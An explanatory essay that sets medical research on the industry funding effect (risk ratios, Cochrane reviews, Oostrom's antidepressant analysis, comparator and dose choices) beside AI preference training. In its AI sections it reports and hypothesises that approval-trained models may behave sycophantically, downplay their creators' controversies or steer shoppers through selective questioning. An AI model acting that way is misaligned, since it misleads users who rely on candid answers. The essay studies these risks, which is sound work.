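# What the industry funding effect in medicine teaches about training AI to please its principal

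## What are the industry funding effect and preference training?

Studies tend to favour a product more when its maker pays for them, a pattern called the industry funding effect. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where drug and device companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on. Preference training is a stage in making AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which a company adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that human or automated judges prefer. The two work in largely different ways, but in both, somebody with a stake in the result also rewards the work. Researchers have studied the medical case for about thirty years, so it seems worth asking whether any of their findings apply to preference training.

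### Trials, sponsors and reviews

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance. In the simplest version, one group gets the experimental treatment and the other gets the comparator, which may be a placebo or a rival drug. Chance makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The outcome is whatever the trial measures to compare the groups, such as deaths, strokes or a score on a depression scale. Doctors give such trials a great deal of weight. Smith (2005), in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, estimated that a favourable trial is worth thousands of pages of advertising to a drug company, because readers discount advertisements but not trials.

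The sponsor is the company or body that pays for a study and has a stake in its result. Sponsors often do more than pay. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that drug companies and their subcontractors design, organise, audit, analyse and write up most of the trials that the companies sponsor. Roughly 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for hire, rather than to independent researchers as grants. So the "researcher" under a sponsor's influence may be a professor who hopes for the next grant, a contractor or an employee.

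One trial rarely settles a question, so reviewers gather many. In a systematic review, they decide in advance which studies qualify, search for all of them, and assess each by stated methods. An ordinary literature review may cover only selected studies, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* advises readers to treat such reviews as opinion pieces. A meta-analysis, which often follows a systematic review, statistically combines the results of the separate studies into a single estimate.

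Researchers on the funding effect use these same tools, but they count studies instead of patients. They treat company funding as the treatment and a result that favours the sponsor's product as the outcome, in place of recovery or death. However, nobody assigns trials to sponsors by chance, as a randomised trial assigns patients to treatments.

### The risk ratio

Researchers usually measure the effect with the risk ratio. "Risk" here means the share of a group in which some event, good or bad, happens. If 50 of 100 independent trials and 64 of 100 sponsored trials favour the new drug, the risks are 0.50 and 0.64, and the risk ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.50, or 1.28. A ratio of 1 would mean that funding made no difference. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, found a similar ratio of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results.

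The baseline of 50 in this example is invented, and the number of extra favourable results depends on it. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that a risk ratio of 0.75 describes both a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3%. Likewise, a ratio of 1.27 adds 13 or 14 favourable results per hundred trials if 50 of 100 independent trials favour the drug, but fewer than three if only 10 do. The baseline also limits how large the ratio can be: if 80 of 100 independent trials favour the drug, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25 even if every sponsored trial does.

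It is easy to confuse the risk ratio with the odds ratio, which divides one group's ratio of favourable to unfavourable results by the other's. In the example, the odds are 64 to 36 among sponsored trials and 50 to 50 among independent ones, so the odds ratio is 1.78. A reader who took this for a risk ratio would greatly overestimate the effect, a mistake Higgins and colleagues call "unfortunately quite common".

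### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. The model learns grammar and a good deal of knowledge this way, but no particular habit of answering questions well.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give several reasons why developers do not stop there. Good example answers are expensive. Qualities such as tone, politeness and safety have no single correct example to copy. And people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

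The developer collects comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Liu and colleagues take a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models, in which a person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. The comparison label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The judge may have known the right name, liked the caution, or simply liked the longer reply.

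From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model itself, with the final layer that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(y) for the score of answer y to a given prompt, and r(y′) for the score of a rival answer. Then

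P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer a 62% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences between scores matter, adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means that judges would tend to prefer the answer to its rivals, but the answer could still be bad.

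The last step is optimisation. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. Since the reward model is an imperfect copy of the judges, a model that chases its scores without limit may learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a constant, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In the ideal case the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

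(probability under the reference model) × e^(r(y)/τ)

A low τ can make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of judges prefer. Suppose the reference model has only two answers to a question and gives them equally often, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other. With τ at 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, exactly as often as the judges would prefer it. With τ at 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

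*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes these two steps, reward learning and then reinforcement learning, as the usual way to learn from preferences. One shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, though it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Another is to leave the model unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score.

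Some rewards don't depend on anyone's approval. When a model writes a computer program or a mathematical proof, the developer can often reward it for passing tests or satisfying a proof checker. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) attribute a checkable reward that favours wrong answers to a badly specified check, and a systematic bias in a preference reward to the judges. The comparison with sponsored research applies to work that is rewarded when somebody likes it, including advice, summaries and reports. This is also where we would expect sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgement call for correction.

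### Whose approval?

In economics and law, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. Problems can arise when the two want different things or when the agent knows something the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this framework to AI and identifies several possible principals. In this comparison, a model's principal is the person or organisation it works for and whose approval its training rewards.

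The user types the question. The deploying business, such as a shop with a customer-service assistant, builds a product on the model. The developer trains the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, instead uses "developer" for the deploying business. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the deploying business's instructions, and those above the user's. It also acknowledges that users may not know about the business's instructions and may have different goals.

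A shopping assistant that shows a buyer several brands, or says that nothing in stock fits, serves the buyer well but can look to the merchant like weak selling, as *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) observes. The AI company also has its own interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a developer that profits from keeping users engaged while it controls the model's training, persona and memory, and calls this a conflict of interest when engagement is at odds with the user's welfare. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. Companies also have an interest in their reputation, and Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies more than those of others.

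*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that which claim should take priority is partly a question of governance, not only of engineering. Putting the user first does not solve the problem, because a user's interests may be inconsistent or change over time. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks what an agent should do in such cases. For example, someone who wants praise for a business plan tonight may wish a year later that the model had criticised it.

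The judges whose choices train the model are often not the people it will serve, so a user's approval may enter training only through stand-ins. This complication has no neat counterpart in a drug trial. The judges also differ in expertise, attention and values, but the basic Bradley-Terry formula treats them all as one person. Liu and colleagues warn that this can leave the model poorly suited to the population it was meant for.

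### Misconduct and defensible choices

The obvious way to get a false result is misconduct, which here means fabricating or manipulating data, concealing side effects, or deliberately lying. This does happen in industry research. Sismondo cites an analysis of litigation documents about the antidepressant citalopram. It found that Forest Laboratories employees had published conclusions on efficacy and safety that the trial data could not support.

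Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, thinks companies mostly don't need to cheat. Fiddling the results would be crude, and peer reviewers might catch it. A company can get the answer it wants from an honest trial by asking the "right" questions. For example, it might test its drug against a low dose of a competitor's. The patients, randomisation and arithmetic would all be real, and if some doctors prescribe doses that low, a reviewer would have little to object to. Smith admits to taking almost a quarter of a century at the journal to notice this.

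A company that picks a weak comparator may know that the choice favors its product, even if the choice is defensible. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the public health professor David Michaels described how companies deliberately manufacture doubt about the hazards of their products by hiring consulting firms to do it. Adrian Hernandez, a research dean at Duke University, described a much gentler influence. He had kept the data from a large trial with fairly neutral results, whose original sponsor had lost interest, and he saw a risk of drifting, without any funder asking, towards research questions that would suit whoever might fund the next analysis.

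Misconduct therefore differs from distortion in having at least one step that an outsider could object to. Distortion may be deliberate or not, so one can look for it in an AI model's work without first deciding whether the model intends anything.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) provides another example involving a shopping assistant. A platform profits from one product and has its assistant ask the customer about a feature on which that product excels. The customer answers truthfully, and a recommender with no information about the sponsorship follows the answers faithfully, but it may still choose a product that suits the customer less well than another. The test is synthetic and doesn't measure real shoppers' losses, but it isolates the effect of choosing what to ask, because every statement in the conversation can be true.

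### The comparison as a hypothesis

Together, these points suggest that a model trained on approval will favour its principal in its work, largely through choices of question, emphasis and wording that each look acceptable when checked. Medical evidence cannot establish this. Testing it requires experiments on models, such as giving a model the same task with and without a hint of what the principal hopes to find, or comparing a model's work before and after preference training. If the work came out the same, the analogy with industry funding would fail.

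There is a serious reason to think the analogy might fail. A drug company can profit from a favourable result that is wrong, while a user who acts on a flattering wrong answer is usually harmed by it. A user who sees this may reward candour, which would push training away from flattery. The table lists the proposed correspondences and where each one fits loosely.

| In medicine | In AI | Where the fit is loose |
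|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Principal | User, deploying business and developer may want different things |
| Researcher | Model | Sponsors often run the trial themselves |
| Trial | Piece of work, such as a report or an answer | Most answers have no protocol and no comparator |
| Continued funding | Reward in training | Reward changes the model directly, and often comes from stand-in judges |

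## How large is the funding effect, and does the sponsor cause it?

The broadest evidence on the size of the effect is still the 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The reviewers found 75 papers that had each sorted a batch of drug or device studies by funding and compared the groups, and they pooled the papers that reported comparable figures. Their main searches ended in February 2015, and Cochrane does not appear to have updated the review.

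| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

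A confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For efficacy the whole range lies above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. The range for harms is consistent with sponsored studies reporting favourable safety results a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often, so it doesn't show the direction of any effect. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

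The risk ratio of 0.83 compares how often conclusions agree with results in sponsored and independent papers. If they agree in 90 of 100 independent papers (an invented baseline), they agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. An older analysis, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003), also found that conclusions varied with funding. Trials with for-profit funding had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the experimental drug as the treatment of choice, and neither the size of the treatment effect nor the adverse events seemed to explain the difference. Because 5.3 is an odds ratio, it does not mean these trials were 5.3 times as likely to recommend the drug. Its confidence interval is also wide, from 2.0 to 14.4.

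An analysis newer than Cochrane's review found a similar gap in 216 trials of invasive heart and blood-vessel treatments from the decade to 2020. The experimental treatment came out ahead in 64.3% of the commercially sponsored trials and 48.5% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.33, according to MDedge's *Spinning of results common in industry-sponsored interventional cardiovascular trials*. But *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder.

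### What the quality checks look for

Cochrane's most important finding may be that sponsored studies did not differ from the rest on most standard checks for risk of bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and assessors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The other checks include whether the researchers generated the random sequence properly, whether the people enrolling patients could foresee which group the next one would join, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they had measured.

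So sloppy methods can't explain the extra favourable results. If anything, good blinding should make a drug look less impressive, because it stops patients' and doctors' hopes from influencing the scores. A reader who kept only the trials that pass the checks would keep most of the sponsored ones, along with their tilt toward favourable results.

The checks test whether a trial is likely to give a wrong answer to its question, but not whether the question was fair or whether the company ran other trials and didn't publish them. If AI models favour their principals in a similar way, checking their answers one at a time for accuracy would also miss much of the bias. This is an inference, since Cochrane's reviewers looked only at drugs and devices.

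### Trials that ask the same question

Counting favourable results across all of medicine is open to confounding. Companies may pay for trials in different diseases, or of better drugs, than other funders do, and then the two groups of trials would differ even if sponsors had no influence. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that many studies of the funding effect are susceptible to this problem.

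One way to reduce it is to compare trials within a single meta-analysis, where they all test much the same treatment for the same condition, and repeat this across many meta-analyses. Researchers call this a meta-epidemiological study, and its usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a drug is meant to prevent strokes. In independent trials, the odds of a stroke on the drug are 0.80 times the odds without it, and in company-funded trials they are 0.72 times. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.72 divided by 0.80, or 0.90. A ratio below 1 means that the company-funded trials show the larger benefit.

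*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight such studies, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so funding may have made no difference. In a planned comparison, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that recorded only whether a company paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that assessed the risk that the funder influenced the trial. This hints that a company's influence over a trial matters more than its money, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

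The same group is now running a much larger analysis, called COMFIT, using unpublished data that other researchers shared. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. About 37% of the trials had some commercial funding, 28% had none, and 35% did not report who paid. A preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) is based on only about a fifth of the data and is not from the planned main analysis. The *Annual Report 2025* of Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the centre that leads the project, gives 2026 as the date for the main publication, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

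The ratio of 0.90 can't be compared directly with Cochrane's 1.27 because the two numbers measure different things. Cochrane's figure compares how often results are favourable, while the ratio of odds ratios measures how much the estimated benefit grows. A small increase in estimated benefit can be enough for many more trials to reach statistical significance, the usual threshold for treating a result as more than luck. Suppose a drug is tested in independent trials of 200 patients each, and a little over a third of the patients suffer the event it should prevent. The drug works just well enough for half of these trials to reach significance. If sponsorship multiplied every trial's odds ratio by 0.90, about 64% would reach it, which gives a risk ratio of 1.28, almost the same as Cochrane's.

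Confusing how often sponsored studies come out favourable with how much they inflate a drug's effect can cause serious errors. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, describes the philosopher Miriam Solomon's proposal to shrink the results of sponsored trials by the average exaggeration. In the example, a drug makes pain relief three times as likely as a placebo does. The correction divides 3 by 2.05, an odds ratio from the Cochrane review, and leaves 1.46. But 2.05 describes how often sponsored studies come out favourable, so it is the wrong number to divide by. If the 3 were an odds ratio, COMFIT's preliminary figure would reduce it only to about 2.7.

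The numbers are also smaller because comparing only trials that share a question removes part of the sponsor's influence along with some of the confounding. A company can get a favourable answer partly by picking an easy question. These studies also generally label a whole trial as commercial or not, which makes the sponsor's effect harder to measure when two companies' drugs compete in the same trial, since the funder may make either one.

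### The same two drugs under different funders

The economist Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a way around that last problem. Different parties often test the same pair of drugs against each other, so Oostrom could compare how a drug did against the same rival in trials that involved its maker and trials that didn't.

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then funded a series of trials against Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, so Oostrom repeated the comparison for every antidepressant and antipsychotic with enough data.

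The trials came from two large meta-analyses that gathered the available double-blind trials, published and unpublished, of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Oostrom checked the original reports to see who had funded each trial. The main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, had ties to an author, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in the authors' acknowledgements or declared conflicts of interest.

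The comparison of paroxetine with placebo shows how the method works. In trials involving the drug's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half. On placebo, 31% did, so paroxetine led by 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a lead of two points. The difference between the two leads, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pairing. The estimated effect was positive in four of the five pairings with placebo, 18 of 25 pairings of two antidepressants, and 9 of 12 pairings of two antipsychotics.

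To combine all this, Oostrom fitted the equation

y = α + β × Sponsor + γ × X + G + ε

y is how well an arm did relative to placebo, or to the weakest arm if there was no placebo. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. X stands for the rating scale and the period of publication, α is a constant, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The important term, G, is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing. It absorbs everything constant about, say, Effexor when tested against Prozac, so β reflects only what changes when the funder changes.

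The sponsor's involvement has an estimated effect (β) of 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. A standard deviation here measures how widely results scatter across arms. The effect is about half the average arm's lead of 0.35. The sponsor's involvement also made an arm 10 percentage points more likely to be significantly better than the others, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to come first in its trial, on a base of 39%.

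### Better drugs, weaker rivals, earlier trials

Sceptics have long argued that the funding effect has an innocent explanation, because companies put their money into drugs they expect to work. Oostrom finds that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and that they also test those drugs against weaker competitors. Both practices make the funding effect look larger in a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials. Neither can explain the 0.17, because that figure comes from comparing trials of the same drug against the same rival.

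Timing is harder to dismiss, because within a pairing, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average. A drug that does well by luck in its first trials is more likely to win approval, and its later results will tend to be lower and closer to its true effect. If the company ran the early trials and academics ran the later ones, that luck would look like an effect of sponsorship. Oostrom tested this and several other possible explanations by changing the analysis.

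| Change to the analysis | Estimated effect of sponsorship |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 0.171 |
| Allow for the order of trials within a pairing | 0.160 |
| Allow for the years since the drug's approval | 0.135 |
| Use only trials published after approval | 0.145 |
| Ignore sponsorship known only from conflict-of-interest statements | 0.147 |
| Give larger trials more weight | 0.100 |
| Allow for dose, length, size and patient characteristics | 0.163 |
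| Compare only arms with similar dose, age, sex and severity | 0.194 |

Timing seems to account for perhaps a fifth of the effect. The effect shrinks most when trials are weighted by enrolment, which suggests it is stronger in smaller trials.

Another innocent explanation is that companies run trials better, with more careful recruitment and fewer dropouts, so a good drug's benefits are more likely to show. This may be partly true, since the weakest arm also did better in sponsored trials. But skill should help both drugs in a trial. When Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with one another, the effect rose to 0.25, on an average lead of 0.30. We would expect this if each company's trials favour its own product, and it is hard to explain by general competence.

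The analysis is still observational, because nobody randomly assigned sponsors to trials. It relies heavily on older drugs, which have had time to attract several funders. The estimate for antipsychotics alone was 0.09, and the true effect could be zero. Psychiatrists also score these outcomes by judgement, which may leave more room for influence than a blood test would. Even so, most of the effect remained after a fair test of the obvious rival explanations.

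### Missing trials

If companies publish their good results and withhold the disappointing ones, a funding effect will appear in the journals even when every trial is sound. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, those that did one standard deviation better were about 15 percentage points more likely to be in a published trial. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 points and may have been due to chance.

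How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the data. So for each visible trial there may be about four in all. The next step was to refill the gaps with copies of the unpublished trials whose results were known:

- Adding each of those trials once cut the funding effect by 20%.
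- Assuming that each of them stood for four cut it by about 50%.
- Assuming that every trial in the data, published or not, was one of four cut it by about 90%.

The last assumption is strong, because it required counting each known unpublished trial 19 times, on the premise that the hidden trials resemble the few that came to light. Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the standard errors are large. It seems safe to say that selective publication matters a great deal in psychiatric drugs, but the 90% figure is better read as one end of a range than as a measurement.

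The estimate for trial design is much lower, at 4%. Oostrom predicted how well each arm should have done given its dose, length, size, dropout rate and patients, and found that on average sponsors had barely picked more favourable conditions. But the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design might account for almost half of the effect, or might work against the sponsor. The test also leaves out the choice of rival drug, which the method holds fixed, and anything that the trial reports did not record. The 4% estimate therefore does not show that design hardly matters in sponsored research.

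The change in the funding effect over time is consistent with selective publication. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that hadn't been registered in advance, which made it harder to hide a trial. The funding effect was about 0.22 in trials published up to then and about 0.07 afterwards. It was close to zero in registered trials, although the data included few of them and the difference is barely suggestive. Rules on reporting results were tightening in the same years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to registration.

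The sponsor's involvement probably made the published record of these drugs look more favorable to a doctor reading the journals than it otherwise would have. It is much less certain whether that involvement changes what happens inside a given trial, and most of these trials may have been accurate.

### Is it a bias at all?

Roig-Loscertales, a philosopher at UNED in Spain, thinks researchers should drop the idea of funding bias. Those who defend the idea, such as Reutlinger (2020), say that a study has this bias when a financially interested sponsor pays for it and its outcome is significantly and systematically wrong. Roig-Loscertales accepts that sponsored studies report favourable results more often, but he disputes that anyone has shown those results to be wrong.

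The argument starts from Cochrane's own definition of bias as a systematic error in the results. To call something a source of bias, he says, one must identify the mechanism, rule out other explanations and show that the mechanism produces errors. He argues that the funding effect meets none of these conditions. In his view, the mechanisms usually cited, such as the choice of comparator or outcome, are legitimate decisions. A trial against a weak comparator correctly answers the question it was designed to answer, and the result would be the same if the government paid for it. Companies also can't design trials as they please, because regulators and ethics committees must approve them first. Publicly funded researchers hire contract research organisations too, so using such firms does not prove manipulation.

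He thinks proof would require evidence that the same drug does better under the same conditions when its maker pays, and he offers a case where it did not. Ranibizumab is an injection for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. It was approved based on two company-funded trials, MARINA and ANCHOR. The US National Eye Institute later paid for CATT, a trial of more than 1,100 patients that compared ranibizumab with a similar drug costing about a fortieth as much. The company trials' results turned out not to be exaggerated. CATT patients on ranibizumab who would have qualified for MARINA gained 9.8 letters on an eye chart, against 7.2 in MARINA itself, and those who would have qualified for ANCHOR gained 10.8, against 11.3 in ANCHOR.

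Much of this is right. Funding alone does not explain how a trial becomes biased, and a reviewer who marks down a trial only because of who paid for it has not identified a flaw in the trial. The point about legitimate choices is also consistent with what Smith, the former *BMJ* editor, says about companies asking the "right" questions.

However, the ranibizumab case is weaker evidence than he suggests. The funding effect is an average, so it can be absent for some drugs. In Oostrom's data, 7 of the 25 pairings of two antidepressants showed no advantage for the sponsor. CATT also had no placebo group, so the case compares how much patients improved in separate trials, not how much the drug outperformed an alternative in each. More importantly, Oostrom made nearly the comparison he asks for, using hundreds of trials, and found a difference.

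His narrower claim holds up better. If selective publication explains most of that difference, the individual trials may contain no error of the kind that Cochrane's definition requires. The error would be in which trials get published, and regulators' advance approval of each protocol does not ensure that the results are. A doctor who reads ten accurate papers and never hears of the other thirty will still misjudge the drug and prescribe accordingly, whether or not we call this bias.

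### A case that runs the other way

Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, showed smaller benefits in animal studies with industry funding than in those without it, which suggests that sponsors don't always push results upwards. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) gathered 63 studies of how statins affect clogged arteries in animals, mostly rabbits and mice, and could pool 49 of them. The effect was −1.99 standard deviations in studies with no industry money and −0.73 in those with some, where a larger negative number means a greater benefit. The gap was far too large to be chance, and it remained when they compared only studies with similar safeguards, such as blinding.

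The gap is large, but only three of the 63 studies were funded solely by industry, and another 16 had mixed funding. Hardly any papers explained what the sponsor had done. The independent studies also disagreed widely with one another, and academics have their own reasons to publish striking results, so the larger figure may be the inflated one.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interest changes as a drug moves forward. Before human trials, a falsely promising result costs the company money, because it will then pay for expensive trials of a drug that fails. Later, a falsely promising result helps to sell the drug. If they are right, the funding effect depends on whether the sponsor gains from a favourable result that is wrong, not simply on whether it pays for the study. An AI user who stands to lose from a flattering wrong answer is in some ways more like a company choosing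 which drug to take into human trials than like one with a drug to sell.

The studies' conclusions fit this explanation less well. Papers with some industry funding reported favourable results less often than independent ones (47% against 72%), although with so few studies that difference could be chance. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded papers concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones. A company that wanted a realistic view of its drug's prospects would have had little use for conclusions more favourable than the data, unless it relied on the data itself and the conclusions were meant for other readers.

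## How can a well-run trial be designed so that the sponsor's drug does better?

A company can tilt a trial in its own drug's favour before the first patient enrols, by choosing the rival drug, its dose, the patients and the measure of success. It can often defend each choice, and then run the trial impeccably. Some of the clearest examples involve schizophrenia drugs, which several companies tested against one another's products in the 1990s and early 2000s.

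### The same drugs, different winners

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. Companies had sponsored 33 of them. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials (the part most busy doctors read), replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then scored each abstract from 1 to 6, according to which drug it favoured.

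The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and the two doctors who scored them never disagreed about which drug an abstract favoured. Peer review made no visible difference, since the sponsor also won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts. But a score of 4 counted as a win for the sponsor, and the doctors could give it to an abstract that called the drugs about equal but found some minor advantage in the sponsor's. The 27 wins therefore don't measure how large the difference between the drugs was.

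When trials compared Lilly's olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone, the drug made by the trial's sponsor tended to do better. The same happened with other pairs of drugs. Heres and colleagues sorted 21 reports on such pairs by sponsor, and only three did not favour the sponsor's drug. They remark that, if the results are taken at face value, "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug". Two of them then read the full reports to look for reasons.

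### Choosing the rival and its dose

The easiest way to make the sponsor's drug do better is to compare it with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites an overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products, or a different dose of the same drug. With these comparisons, the company never has to report that a competitor's drug works better. In Oostrom's psychiatric data, the alternatives a drug was compared with were, on average, 0.13 standard deviations weaker in sponsored trials than in other trials.

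Companies have a good reason to run placebo trials, which show whether a drug works at all. The FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends them for new antidepressants, alongside trials against the current standard treatment.

When a trial compares the sponsor's drug with another drug rather than a placebo, the other drug's dose can affect which one does better. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline for companies, advises asking whether the drug that seems less effective was given at too low a dose, and whether the drug that seems harder to tolerate was given at too high a dose. Heres and colleagues found possible examples of both.

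| Drug | What the dosing evidence supported | What some trials did | Likely effect on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 4–8 mg a day | Allowed 10 or 12 mg, or ruled out 4 mg | More side effects, with no extra benefit |
| Clozapine | Up to 600 mg a day, or even 900 mg, in illness that resists treatment | Averaged under 400 mg | Weaker benefit |
| Olanzapine | 20 mg a day as the most effective dose | Stopped at 15 mg | Weaker benefit |

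Risperidone is the most striking case. Studies in the mid-1990s showed that doses above 8 mg caused more movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without working better. Janssen, which makes risperidone, used 2–6 mg in its own trials, or less in elderly patients, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Ziprasidone Versus Risperidone in Patients With Acute Exacerbation* (Addington, Pantelis and colleagues, 2004) reports an eight-week trial of Pfizer's drug ziprasidone in which patients on risperidone received 6–10 mg a day. That range excluded 4 mg, the dose other researchers were by then recommending.

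A sponsor could defend many of these doses. Companies often took them from the rival manufacturer's package insert, and the earliest trials began before anyone had the better evidence. To end such arguments, Heres and colleagues propose that the sponsor ask the rival drug's maker what dose to use.

Sponsors also decide how quickly the dose rises. Doctors have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. A slow schedule delays the drug's benefit, which gives the other drug an advantage in a short trial. A fast schedule may cause more side effects. Giving everyone a fixed dose avoids this problem, but it makes the trial less like practice, where doctors adjust the dose to the patient.

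### Which patients?

Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several newer drugs entered trials against it. Some of the patients in those trials may already have taken risperidone without success, and the reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose risperidone and a new drug each help 60% of patients who have tried neither, but a third of the trial's recruits have already failed on risperidone. Of that third, 20% would respond if given risperidone again, and 45% would respond to the new drug. Across the whole trial, 55% respond to the new drug and 47% to risperidone. The new drug leads by eight points, even though the two are equally good for a patient starting treatment.

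Testing a new drug in people whom the old one has failed is legitimate. The FDA calls the result clinically valuable, as long as nobody applies it to patients who have not tried the old drug. The FDA also notes that Black patients usually respond poorly to two common classes of blood pressure drug, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors, so a trial comparing one of these with a new drug only in Black patients would tend to favour the new drug. Such a trial could still be informative about those patients.

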